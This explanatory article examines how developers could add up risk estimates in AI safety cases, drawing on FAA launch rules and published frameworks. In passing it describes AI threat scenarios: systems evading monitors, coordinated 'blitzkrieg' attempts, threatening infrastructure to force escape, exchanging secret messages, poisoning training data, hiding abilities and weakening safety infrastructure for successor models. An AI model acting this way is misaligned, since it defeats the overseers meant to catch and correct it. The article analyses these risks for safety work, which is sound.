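Like aviation's limit per flight hour, these limits let yearly risk grow with traffic. The FAA counted 238 licensed launches from 1989 to early 2013, or about ten a year. If each had carried the maximum risk allowed today, there would have been one casualty every thousand years on average. The FAA expects 10,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2035 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*). At the same limit, that would mean an average of one casualty a year.

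The FAA did have a yearly limit for one part of the risk. It allowed at most 6,412 aircraft in any 12 months to fly through the outer parts of the zones where launch debris might fall. According to *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* (Head, 2026), this cap gave the agency 95% confidence that debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years. The FAA removed the cap in June 2026, as launches were becoming more frequent.

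The FAA has also suggested a yearly risk budget for the whole launch industry, based on the industry's value to the country and compared with other kinds of transportation. Each mission's limit would depend on the rocket's capabilities, such as how much it could carry to orbit. Some members of the FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee were interested, but the committee did not agree on any approach. AI regulators would face the same choice if each new model had its own full budget, because ten models that each used a budget of 0.1% a year could together carry a yearly risk of nearly 1%.

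## The 2024 framework that adds probabilities across an AI safety case

The FAA can add the risks from debris, toxic release and blast because analysts estimate all three in expected casualties. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed a framework for combining risks across an AI safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety researchers at the University of York, note in their critique *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that two major international reports draw on this framework to define safety cases, and that the UK AI Security Institute has built on its arguments. But they find that most work on safety cases for advanced AI is qualitative, so developers have had little practice with the arithmetic.

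### Six steps

Clymer and colleagues modeled the framework on engineering methods for listing the ways a system can fail and the effects of each failure. The developer analyzes an "AI macrosystem", which includes all the AI models, ordinary software and people involved in a deployment. An example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs.

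| Step | What the developer does | Where a probability can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the macrosystem and the deployment decision | Describes the proposal, such as giving 1,000 test users access to a chatbot | Nowhere yet, but this step fixes the setting for every later number |
| 2. Specify unacceptable outcomes | Splits "no catastrophe" into narrower claims, such as "the weights stay on our servers" | The limit for each outcome |
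| 3. Justify deployment assumptions | Defends claims that don't depend on how the AI behaves, such as that outsiders can't steal the weights without its help | The chance that each assumption holds |
| 4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems | Picks out small groups, such as an AI agent and the "watchdog" model that monitors it | Nowhere |
| 5. Assess each subsystem alone | Argues that none is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself | The chance of a serious attempt, and the chance that it succeeds |
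| 6. Assess the whole macrosystem | Argues that subsystems are unlikely to cause one together | The chance of a catastrophe through interaction |

An allocation rule would belong in step 2, but the framework doesn't include one.

### Probabilities in a tree of claims

The developer draws the argument as a type of flow chart called goal structuring notation, which is standard in British safety cases. The top claim is that the system is safe to deploy, and lines lead down to the claims and evidence that support it. The developer can then estimate the probability that each claim is true and combine the estimates. Clymer and colleagues make this step optional for AI, but many industries assess risk this way. Engineers have done it for some NASA spacecraft.

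There are two rules for combining the probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(A | B) is the probability of A if B is true. The first rule is for arguments that need both claims, and the second is for arguments where either claim is enough.

Clymer and colleagues use both in an argument that explains a safety standard Anthropic had adopted. A system is probably safe if it cannot copy itself and survive on the internet, or if its weights are secure and the company monitors it well enough. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 95% chance that the weights are secure and, if they are, a 90% chance that the monitoring is good enough (these figures are invented). The chance that both protections hold is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. If there is also an 80% chance that the system could not copy itself and survive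 on the internet even when the protections fail, the chance that the argument holds is 1 − 0.2 × 0.145, or 97.1%.

Using the same 80% whether or not the protections hold would be a mistake. A system that can defeat monitoring is probably more capable than one that can't, so it is also more likely to be able to replicate. If the 80% should be 40% when the protections fail, the chance that the argument holds falls to 91.3%, and the chance that it fails triples.

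All these figures measure confidence in claims, so 8.7% is not the risk of catastrophe. But the same rules also apply to events.

### Why developers can add separate bounds

Developers can add per-threat bounds, and the sum is an upper limit on the total risk however the threats depend on one another. This follows from the second rule. Let A be a catastrophe by one route and B a catastrophe by another. Multiplying out the rule gives

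P(A or B) = P(B) + P(A | not B) × [1 − P(B)] = P(B) + P(A and not B)

The last term is the probability that A happens without B. It cannot be larger than P(A), which also includes the cases where both happen. Therefore

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

This is the union bound for two threats. Applying the same argument to the single event "A or B" and a third threat, C, extends the bound to three threats.

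The exact rule requires a conditional probability, such as the chance of a biological attack given that no cyber catastrophe has occurred. Nobody has good evidence for such a number. The union bound avoids this problem because it needs only one probability for each threat.

The total also cannot be less than the probability of the most likely threat, because whenever that threat occurs, at least one threat has occurred. This lower limit applies to the true probabilities, not to the bounds, since a threat with a bound of 0.025% might have a true probability close to zero.

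Expected harm follows the same pattern. When losses may overlap, the combined expected loss lies between the largest single expected loss and the sum of the individual expected losses, as Srivastava (2026) shows in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorize AI systems.

The sum is valid only if every figure is a true upper bound. Best guesses are not enough, because four guesses that are each too low add up to a total that is too low. As in the budget condition, the bounds must also cover the same period and use the same definition of catastrophe, and the list of threats must be complete.

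Completeness is probably the hardest of these conditions to meet. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested that many current risk models effectively give a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A sum can therefore be an upper limit on the risk from the listed threats and still underestimate the total risk. Even a list of every possible malfunction and misuse would be incomplete because, as Srivastava points out, a system can cause harm while behaving exactly as intended.

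One check is for someone else to make a second list of threats. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers independently work out how a system could cause harm and compare the result with the developer's analysis. The "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed has a similar purpose. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. These objections are a reason to doubt the format, but an independent list of threats would be useful in any format.

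### When dependence matters

The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe from four equally likely threats, under different assumptions about how they are related.

| Probability of each threat | Sum | If independent | If they always occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025% | 0.1% | 0.09996% | 0.025% |
| 10% | 40% | 34.4% | 10% |

The sum is exact if no two threats can occur together. The figures for independent threats come from 1 − (1 − p)⁴, where p is each threat's probability.

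For a budget of around 0.1%, proving that threats are independent is pointless because it lowers the total by less than one part in 2,500. Independence makes a noticeable difference when each threat has a probability of 10%. The sum also becomes less useful as probabilities rise, and eleven such threats would add up to 110%.

Strong overlap matters even when the probabilities are small. If the four threats always occurred together, the total probability would be a quarter of the sum of their probabilities. Ignoring overlap could lead a developer to cancel an acceptable deployment, but not to approve an unacceptable one. The developer therefore has more reason than evaluators to investigate overlap, and evaluators can use the sum until the developer produces evidence of it.

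Overlap also affects how bad the outcome would be. If four threats each have a 1-in-4,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and always occur together, there is a 1-in-4,000 chance of four catastrophes at once. If they never coincide, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 1 in 1,000, but only one would occur. The expected number of catastrophes is the same, but a regulator with stricter limits for worse outcomes might accept only the second case.

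Dependence is more dangerous within a single threat, when harm occurs only if several safeguards all fail, such as two monitors that tend to miss the same actions. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) explains that when failures tend to happen together, the chance that at least one occurs goes down, but the chance that they all occur goes up. Developers therefore need evidence that failures are independent before multiplying their probabilities, but not before adding them.

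Developers often lack this evidence. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, most current risk models are built on the assumption that their inputs are independent, which modelers can rarely justify. For example, an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. If a developer treats these abilities as independent, the bound for cyberattacks may be too low, and the error carries into the total when the bounds are added. Arguments can also share weaknesses, a concern that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises about techniques for making AI systems behave as intended.

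### Routes counted twice and routes left out

Threats can overlap because they can share a cause. Someone who steals a model's weights could remove its safeguards and use it to plan an attack, and the stolen model might also escape human control on the thief's computers. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.03% from misuse and 0.03% from loss of control, and each figure includes the same 0.01% chance of a theft that leads to both. The true total is 0.05%, but adding the two figures gives 0.06%, a cautious overestimate, because the shared 0.01% is counted twice.

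A developer could avoid double counting by assigning each route to a single threat, based on what goes wrong first. Everyone would have to follow the same rule. Otherwise, the misuse team might leave theft to the security team while the security team assumes the misuse team has covered it.

The framework makes this kind of gap easy to create. Control and trustworthiness arguments take it as a starting point that the weights are secure, which the developer is supposed to justify in step 3. The resulting bounds apply only while that assumption holds, so the total needs another term:

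P(catastrophe) ≤ sum of the bounds if the weights are secure + P(theft) × P(catastrophe | theft)

If the bounds add up to 0.1%, the chance of theft is 1%, and a theft has a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the extra term is 0.05%. This raises the total by half, to 0.15%.

Clymer and colleagues note that human misuse and autonomous AI behavior could combine to cause a catastrophe, such as when AI systems help bad actors develop a weapon of mass destruction. The misuse team might test whether criminals can get dangerous help from a model that is trying to refuse, while the loss-of-control team might test whether a hostile model can escape without human help. Both teams' risk bounds could be correct without covering the case where a hostile model and a criminal work together.

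The union bound is still valid in this case, but the list is missing a threat. The developer has to add a term for the combination:

total ≤ p(misuse alone) + p(loss of control alone) + p(the two working together)

Four threats form six possible pairs, and ten threats form 45. Developers could probably dismiss most pairs quickly, but someone would have to look at them first.

In a control argument, the framework lets the developer test some of these combinations. The developer lists which of its models might be untrustworthy, estimates the probability of each combination, and has a red team test how much harm each combination could cause. If there is a 5% chance that only the agent is untrustworthy, and it would then have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, this case adds 0.005% to the total risk. If there is a 0.1% chance that both the agent and its watchdog are untrustworthy, and they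 would then have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, that case adds 0.02%, which is four times as much even though the combination is 50 times less likely.

An experiment on AI agents found both overlap and interaction. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models everyday computer tasks, such as changing a password, and added four hazards:

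- a message from someone other than the user, asking the agent to change the task
- text planted in a record, telling the agent to do something unrelated
- a request that would require changes in an app outside the task
- an error message that did not reveal whether an action had gone through

When the researchers added the four hazards one at a time, the worst lowered the average success rate by 31.8 percentage points, and the four separate losses summed to 67.3 points. With all four present together, the rate fell by 38.2 points, much closer to the largest single loss than to the sum. Lia and Roy Dipta suggest that the hazards often caused the same tasks to fail.

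Up to 18.9% of the failures in the combined runs did not occur in any of the matching single-hazard runs. Interaction between hazards could also help an agent. Claude Fable 5.1's success rate fell by 51 points when the only hazard was a message from someone other than the user, but by 40.6 points when all four hazards were present. The other hazards seem to have changed how it responded to the message.

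That result shows a weakness in testing threats one at a time. The lower limit on the damage from four hazards together is the damage from the worst one alone. Both this limit and the upper one assume that each hazard is equally harmful whether or not the others are present. A bound measured for one threat alone may therefore be too low in a deployment where other things are also going wrong. The percentages come from ordinary task failures, so they are weak evidence about catastrophes, but red teams could copy the design by testing threats both separately and together. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a central challenge in modeling AI risk is capturing how different routes to harm depend on one another.

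### Many copies and the first caught attempt

In step 5, the developer estimates the chance that at least one subsystem causes a catastrophe without help from the others. The obvious method gives each of n subsystems an independent probability p, so the total is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A company may run a million copies of the same model. If each copy is a subsystem with a one-in-a-million risk, the total is 63%. To reduce the total to 0.1%, the developer would have to show that each subsystem's risk is about one in a billion.

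Clymer and colleagues reject this formula for several reasons. The one they explain in detail is that developers can react to failed attempts. If a company catches an AI system trying to copy its weights out, it will probably watch similar systems more closely, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed.

Copies of one model are also unlikely to be independent. They have the same weights, so an input that makes one misbehave may do the same to the rest. In the extreme case, either all million copies misbehave or none do. If each copy has a one-in-a-million risk, the probability of catastrophe would then be one in a million instead of 63%, but a catastrophe would involve a million hostile copies at once.

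To show the effect of a response, Clymer and colleagues consider a strict policy. As soon as the developer sees a clear and competent attempt by an AI system to cause a catastrophe, it withdraws all its AI systems until evaluators approve the safety case again. The risk then has two parts:

risk = P(at least one competent attempt) × P(an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one)

Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that the developer catches it. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed, and the system can try again. The chance of success on the first attempt is s, the chance of success on the second after an unnoticed failure is (1 − s − c) × s, and so on. If attempts are independent and could continue indefinitely, these chances add up to

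s / (s + c)

Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed and the developer catches 49%. The chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is 0.01 / 0.50, or 2%. If the developer did not respond to the attempts it caught, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the chance that any system makes a competent attempt is 5%, the risk is 0.05 × 2%, or 0.1%. Running more copies can make a first attempt more likely, but the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one stays at or below 2%, however many attempts follow.

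The policy also changes how risks add up across threats. For example, AI systems might try either to steal weights or to sabotage a power grid, with every attempt of either kind having the odds above. Analyzed separately, each threat has a 2% chance of success once attempts begin, and the sum is 4%. But if the developer shuts everything down after catching either kind of attempt, the total is still 2%, because the first attempt that succeeds or gets caught determines the outcome for both threats. If the developer instead blocks only the kind of attempt it has caught, the total rises to almost 4%.

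A developer should claim this reduction only if it would shut its systems down after catching an attempt. Clymer and colleagues call the policy relatively extreme and expect that a company might instead withdraw only some systems or spend more on monitoring. Withdrawing every system would be expensive, and a company might persuade itself that an attempt was not serious. The calculation also leaves out attempts by malicious users, which may be so common that no company would shut down after catching one.

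AI systems might also learn from failures that nobody notices, in which case their attempts are not independent. The paper suggests giving systems several practice attempts before measuring how often they succeed. If practice raised the success rate in the example from 1% to 5% and the developer still caught 49% of attempts, the chance of success before detection would rise from 2% to 9.3%.

### Subsystems that act together

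A response policy works only if attempts happen one after another. If 100 copies make independent attempts at once, each with a 1% chance of success, there is again a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and the developer has no time to react. Clymer and colleagues call this a "blitzkrieg". In step 6, the developer looks for this and other strategies that are easier for many subsystems than for one. For example, AI systems that run essential infrastructure could threaten to shut it down unless the developers help them escape. A large group might also pool its intelligence to develop a weapon that no single system could.

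Because the bounds from step 5 cover only what each subsystem can do alone, the total needs another term:

total ≤ risk from subsystems acting alone + risk from subsystems acting together

This second risk is hard to measure because a developer cannot easily train a thousand AI systems to take over a mock company and see whether they succeed. Clymer and colleagues suggest two indirect methods. A developer could estimate how many secret messages the systems could exchange before monitoring caught them. It could also measure how much better the systems' weapons research becomes as their number grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. The systems might hide their abilities in such a test, but Clymer and colleagues think checking a random sample of their work would expose extreme cases.

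The developer also has to consider why many systems would misbehave at once. They might all be hiding the same goals, or a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training) might spread between systems. Clymer and colleagues cite research in which a jailbroken model tried to pass the jailbreak on to others. The developer could restrict communication between systems and quarantine any that misbehave, but a jailbreak could spread widely before it had visible effects.

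These methods produce evidence about what a group of systems could do and why it might do so. The framework has a probability formula for successive attempts but none for turning this evidence into a probability of joint action, so that estimate would rest mostly on judgment.

Step 6 also covers only systems running in the same deployment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how a current model could weaken a company's safety infrastructure, either deliberately or because staff come to rely on it too much, and a later model could exploit the weakness. Both models could stay within their budgets if evaluators judged each one only on the harm it caused during its own deployment. To include this risk, evaluators would have to count any weaknesses the first model leaves for its successors against the first model's budget.

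## The cyber inability template and the confidence figures put on it

Clymer and colleagues explained how to combine probabilities in a safety case, but a developer still needs a detailed argument to apply them to. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides an argument about cyberattacks that developers could adapt to their own models, but it contains no probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives confidence figures for a small part of that argument.

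### What the developer claims

The template's main claim is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer splits this into two claims. The first is that, even without safeguards, the system would not meaningfully help attackers who use conventional methods. The second is that it poses no risk of novel kinds of attack.

To support the first claim, the developer chooses risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 to spend, uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Meaningful help would raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. The developer then tests the AI system on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a string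 of text hidden in a target computer system. If the AI system scores no higher than an apprentice would, the developer concludes that it cannot provide meaningful help.

Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest risk models, because a system that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones. But such a system could still help skilled attackers work faster, and they leave the volume of attacks to future research. The argument also fails if the tests don't bring out everything the system can do. Mythos Preview completed the simulated 32-step network attack and would probably not pass, so the template now suits weaker models.

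Developers cannot write tests for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on evidence that the developer will monitor for novel attacks, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. This part is closer to a control argument than to an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues list two doubts ("defeaters") about it: harm may happen before anyone can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product. Feakins and colleagues add that the template attaches the evidence directly to the claim, without an argument for why it is enough.

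A full safety case would combine the cyber argument with arguments about biological weapons, loss of control and other dangers. It would also have to claim that these arguments cover every major kind of risk, and that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total, which is the budget condition in words. Goemans and colleagues leave both claims outside their template and expect developers to support them with assessments by third parties, including governments. They also define "unacceptable" only in words, because they think nobody can yet reliably check a system against a numerical threshold. That is reasonable, but it gives evaluators no numbers to add up.

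### Seven components and two calculations

Barrett and colleagues expanded the claim about novel attacks into a more detailed, hypothetical argument. One part is that the developer needs at most seven days to respond to a new type of attack: one to detect it, five to revise the safety case, and one to take the system offline.

Each step has supporting evidence and a side-claim about that evidence, such as that tests of the shutdown procedure resemble a real emergency. The seventh component is a side-claim that the steps follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues gave each component an invented confidence:

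| Part of the argument | Confidence based on the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within 1 day | 60% | 80% |
| Revision within 5 days | 90% | 90% |
| Shutdown within 1 day | 80% | 70% |
| No delay between steps | none | 80% |

They combined the figures in two ways, both from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and testing safety cases. The "product" method multiplies the confidences:

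0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

The "sum of doubts" method adds up the chances that each component is false and subtracts the total from 1:

1 − (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2) = −0.5

A negative result counts as zero, since a probability cannot be negative. Multiplying the confidences in the components gives the correct overall confidence only if the components are independent. By the union bound, subtracting the sum of the doubts from one gives a valid lower limit on confidence whether or not they are independent. The sum is exact only when no two components can be false together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that it is exact when the doubts are independent.

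They then asked how much confidence each component would need for the whole fragment to reach 95%, if all seven were equal. Calling that confidence x, the two methods give almost the same answer:

Sum of doubts: 1 − 7(1 − x) = 0.95, so x = 99.29%

Product: x⁷ = 0.95, so x = 99.27%

In the first calculation, the developer has a total doubt of 5% to divide among seven components, or about 0.7% each. As with a risk budget, the shares need not be equal. If nobody can raise confidence in prompt detection above 97%, that component takes up 3%, and the other six have to share the remaining 2%.

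Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% confidence would be very hard to reach for claims about how a company will behave in an emergency. A whole safety case would also have many more components, and if it had fifty, each would need 99.9% confidence.

These methods may understate confidence. The seven-day claim could be true even if a component is false, because a developer that took two days to detect an attack might revise the safety case in three days. The components may also succeed or fail together, since the same staff and budget could support all three steps. In that case the chance that all seven hold could be well above 17%, although it can't exceed the 60% for the least likely component. A more thorough safety case can also get a lower score simply because it states more of its assumptions.

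Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, accept that the absolute figures mean little and recommend using them for comparisons. In the example, resolving a doubt about detection would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving one about shutdown would raise it only to 20%. A developer could reasonably use this comparison to decide which doubt to investigate first, even without trusting any of the seven percentages in the table.

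### A panel of chatbots

Any such calculation needs a source for the component figures. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. Instead of people, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, in 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst.

Each copy estimated the probability of an event. If the standard deviation of the answers was below 10 percentage points, the process stopped. Otherwise the copies saw the results and estimated again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted toward copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

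The researchers tested the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than the Metaculus forecasts did. The researchers then asked the panel about eight of the template's defeaters. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 71% for cyber risks outpacing monitoring and 67% for developers having incentives not to shut systems down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model could scheme its way past the fine-tuning meant to reveal its abilities. The results varied little when the researchers repeated the process ten times.

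Repeatable answers can still be wrong, because fifty copies of one model have the same training and the same knowledge gaps, and telling one of them that it is an economist gives it no new information. The defeaters are also harder to score than forecasting questions. "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has no date and no test to settle it, so good results on Metaculus questions are weak evidence that the 71% is accurate. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, possibly with help from AI. They did not use the panel for the seven components, so the 17% comes entirely from invented figures.

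### From confidence to risk

A 95% confidence figure, even if reliable, would be confidence in a claim rather than the probability that a deployed system is safe. Barrett and colleagues write that probability as a function of the claim and the confidence in it, but do not specify the function.

A simple version is enough for a risk budget. Let c be the confidence in a claim, and p the highest probability of catastrophe that the claim allows. If the claim is true, the risk is at most p. If it is false and nothing else is known, the risk could be as high as 1. Therefore

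P(catastrophe) ≤ c × p + (1 − c) × 1 ≤ p + (1 − c)

If a developer has 95% confidence in a claim that there is no risk (p = 0), the upper bound on total risk is still 5%, which is 50 times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues used as an example. The true risk may be far lower, but the developer cannot establish that from this argument alone.

Making the claim less ambitious helps a little. Barrett and colleagues suggest replacing "no unacceptable risk" with a claim that the probability of a stated level of harm is at most some percentage, which might deserve more confidence. If a developer could be 99% confident that the risk is at most 0.5%, the bound would fall from 5% to 1.5%, which is still 15 times too high.

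A regulator could avoid the problem by setting two limits, such as 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1%. This rule is coherent, but it does not limit the total probability of catastrophe, because a developer could comply even if a catastrophe were nearly certain in the remaining 5% of cases.

### Evidence about what happens if the claim is false

The better remedy is to find out how dangerous the system would be if the claim were false. Let q be an upper limit on the risk in that case. The deployment fits a budget of B if

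c × p + (1 − c) × q ≤ B

For a budget of 0.1%, the highest acceptable values of q are:

| Confidence in the claim | If the claim allows no risk | If the claim allows a risk of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 1.05% |
| 99% | 10% | 5.05% |
| 99.9% | 100% | about 50% |

These figures assume that one threat can use the whole budget. If that threat had only a quarter of the budget, a claim of no risk made with 95% confidence would require a q of 0.5% or less.

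A developer might be able to show that q is low for the cyber template. The claim about conventional attacks is false once the system can raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice. Many people already have an apprentice's skills, and few of them cause catastrophes. The developer could combine data on what such people do with estimates of how many more there would be. This evidence would help most if test scores were far below the threshold, because a large error would then be unlikely.

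A fast shutdown could also lower q by shortening the time at risk. If a false claim meant a 5% chance of catastrophe spread evenly over a year, limiting the exposure to seven days would reduce that chance to about 0.1%. But the developer would first have to notice the problem, and the seven days in Barrett and colleagues' example start only when an attack begins.

Another option is to add a second argument, such as one showing that safeguards would stop attackers even if the model could help them. Confidence in this argument has to be judged assuming the first claim is false. If that confidence is 90%, and the first claim has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that both arguments fail is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. Without other evidence about the risk when the first claim is false, the second argument would need 98% confidence to reduce that chance to 0.1%, even if each claim, when true, ruled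 out all risk.

### Four arguments at 95%

A safety case that covers four threats needs all four arguments to hold. If each has 95% confidence, the chance that at least one fails is at most 4 × 5%, or 20%, so confidence that all four hold is at least 80%. If the arguments are independent, it is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. It reaches 95% only if all four would fail in exactly the same circumstances.

The chance of at least one false claim is therefore up to 20%. Without evidence about what happens in that case, the bound on total risk is 20% plus whatever the four claims allow. Reducing the bound to 0.1% through confidence alone would require at least 99.975% confidence in each argument, even if each claimed that there was no risk.

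A less demanding target of 95% for the whole safety case would still require 98.75% for each argument. If each argument had seven components, like Barrett and colleagues' fragment, every component would need about 99.8%.

### Figures in other published sketches

Other researchers have sketched safety cases for different threats, and some of those cases contain numbers that look as if they could be used in a risk budget.

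*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) considers scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It expresses the risk as a product of three probabilities: that the system can scheme, that it will if it can, and that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. The paper gives no values for these probabilities and warns that numerical estimates made with current methods would very likely be miscalibrated.

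Balesni and colleagues do use numbers in a hypothetical example, where an AI agent prepares training data for other models. The agent might poison the data so that a model trained to process invoices sends payments to an account the agent controls. In a simulation without monitoring, it succeeds about half the time. The developer then adds automated monitors, which miss 1% of attacks, and human reviewers, who miss 0.5% of the attacks the monitors flag. Together, the monitors and reviewers miss 1% + 99% × 0.5%, or 1.495%, of attacks. Half of the missed attacks fail because of the agent's own mistakes, so about 0.75% of attacks succeed. The evaluator accepts this rate, but Balesni and colleagues do not explain what limit the evaluator applied.

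The 0.75% is the chance that an attack succeeds if the agent attempts one. It would bound the risk from this threat only if the developer shut the agent down after catching an attack, as the example assumes. If the agent could keep trying, 100 independent attempts would have a 53% chance of at least one success.

The example also includes 1,000 "honeypots", which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and the agent acts safely in 99.9% of them. The remaining 0.1% is a rate per opportunity, so multiplying it by 0.75% gives the risk from a single opportunity, which is less than one in 100,000. If the agent had 1,000 similar but independent opportunities in use, it would have a 63% chance of attempting at least one attack, and the risk would be about 0.5%.

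*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses symbols where Balesni and colleagues use example figures. It considers an AI research agent that learns to give correct answers by debating another AI system in front of a judge. The developer would argue that the agent errs in at most a fraction ε of its actions, and that sabotaging research would take at least Z bad actions. If the agent took 10,000 actions and ε were 0.1%, it would make about ten errors on average. That might be safe if sabotage took 100 bad actions, but not if it took five. An error rate is therefore of little use for judging the risk of catastrophe without an estimate of Z. Buhl and colleagues state their claims as true or false to keep the sketch readable, but recommend using probabilities in a real safety case.

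Work on misuse also leaves the risk limit unspecified. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out an argument that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above "some threshold". It gives the developer one month to notice and respond to rising risk, and describes that period as an arbitrary placeholder. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says such safety cases aim to show that misuse risk is "tolerably low". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates an inability argument with capability "red lines" that a system must not cross, but does not claim that the argument would be sufficient.

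| Source | Figure | What it measures | Status of the figure | Limit on acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goemans and colleagues | None | Claims are true or false | Probabilities left to future work | "Unacceptable", in words |
| Barrett and colleagues | 95% overall, 99.3% per component | Confidence in claims | Illustrative target and the result calculated from it | Symbols for dollars, lives and probability |
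| Barrett and colleagues | 19% to 73% | Probability that a defeater holds | Estimates by a language model | Not applicable |
| Balesni and colleagues | 0.75% | Success rate of attempted attacks | Hypothetical | Evaluator accepts 0.75% without a stated limit |
| Balesni and colleagues | 0.1% | Share of honeypots in which the agent misbehaves | Hypothetical | None stated |
| Buhl and colleagues | ε and Z | Error rate, and bad actions needed for an unacceptable outcome | Symbols | "Unacceptable outcomes", in words |
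| *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* | One month | Time to notice and respond to rising risk | Arbitrary stand-in | "Some threshold" |

None of these figures is a probability of catastrophe, so adding them would not give the total risk. An evaluator could turn two of them into bounds by assuming the worst wherever information is missing. Suppose that the evaluator had 95% confidence in the whole cyber argument, which implied no risk if correct, that the agent in the scheming example was certain to attempt an attack, and that any successful attack was a catastrophe. The bounds would then be 5% for the cyber threat and 0.75% for scheming, for a total of 5.75%. Most of that total comes from not knowing what would happen if the cyber claim were false, so evidence on that question would lower it far more than better monitoring of the agent.

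Balesni and colleagues avoid adding up the risks by reasoning that if no single risk is unacceptable, the overall risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues assume the same in a simplified example, though their full template treats it as a claim that needs support. This reasoning holds only if "acceptable" means that each risk fits within its share of a common total, and neither sketch assigns shares.

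## The misuse safeguards case: a bound on added risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum, Robert Kirk and colleagues (2025), comes closest of the sketches to producing a number for a risk budget. It describes how a developer could estimate the expected harm per year from one threat. But the result is a marginal bound, a limit on the harm an AI assistant adds, so an evaluator can't simply add it to absolute bounds on other threats.

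The developer in the example already knows that its assistant could help people cause large-scale harm, which rules out an inability argument. The developer relies instead on safeguards, including training the assistant to refuse, filters on requests and answers, identity checks and account bans. The attackers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000 each. The developer has to argue separately that the assistant can't add to the risk in other ways, such as by helping experts.

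### Turning red-team results into time

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the help a novice would need. Red team members then try to get the assistant to fulfill them, and the developer records how many requests each member succeeds with and how long it takes. Each answer receives a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards.

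The developer tests account bans separately, because a red team that kept losing its accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, red team members keep their accounts, but the developer adds to their recorded time for each ban they would have received. A second red team tests how hard it is to get around the identity checks, and the developer uses the result to set how much time each ban adds.

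These results bound the risk only if the red team is at least as capable as the attackers. The developer therefore pays red-team members for success, gives them no stake in the company, and lets them attempt the requests in any order, which real attackers could not do.

### The uplift model

The developer then uses an "uplift model" to convert time into risk. In any scenario, the expected harm per year is

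R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance that an attempt succeeds, taking into account how long different attackers keep trying.

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Expert judgment |
| D | Expected damage from each success | Expert judgment |
| f(t) | How the time that attackers will spend is distributed | Expert judgment |
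| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds without the assistant | Expert judgment |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per unit of time without safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Time needed to evade safeguards for r requests | Red team |

Safeguards slow attackers down. Someone who could make r requests in time r/Q without safeguards needs r/Q + E(r) to get equally far with them, so the success curve for the safeguarded assistant, p_post, satisfies

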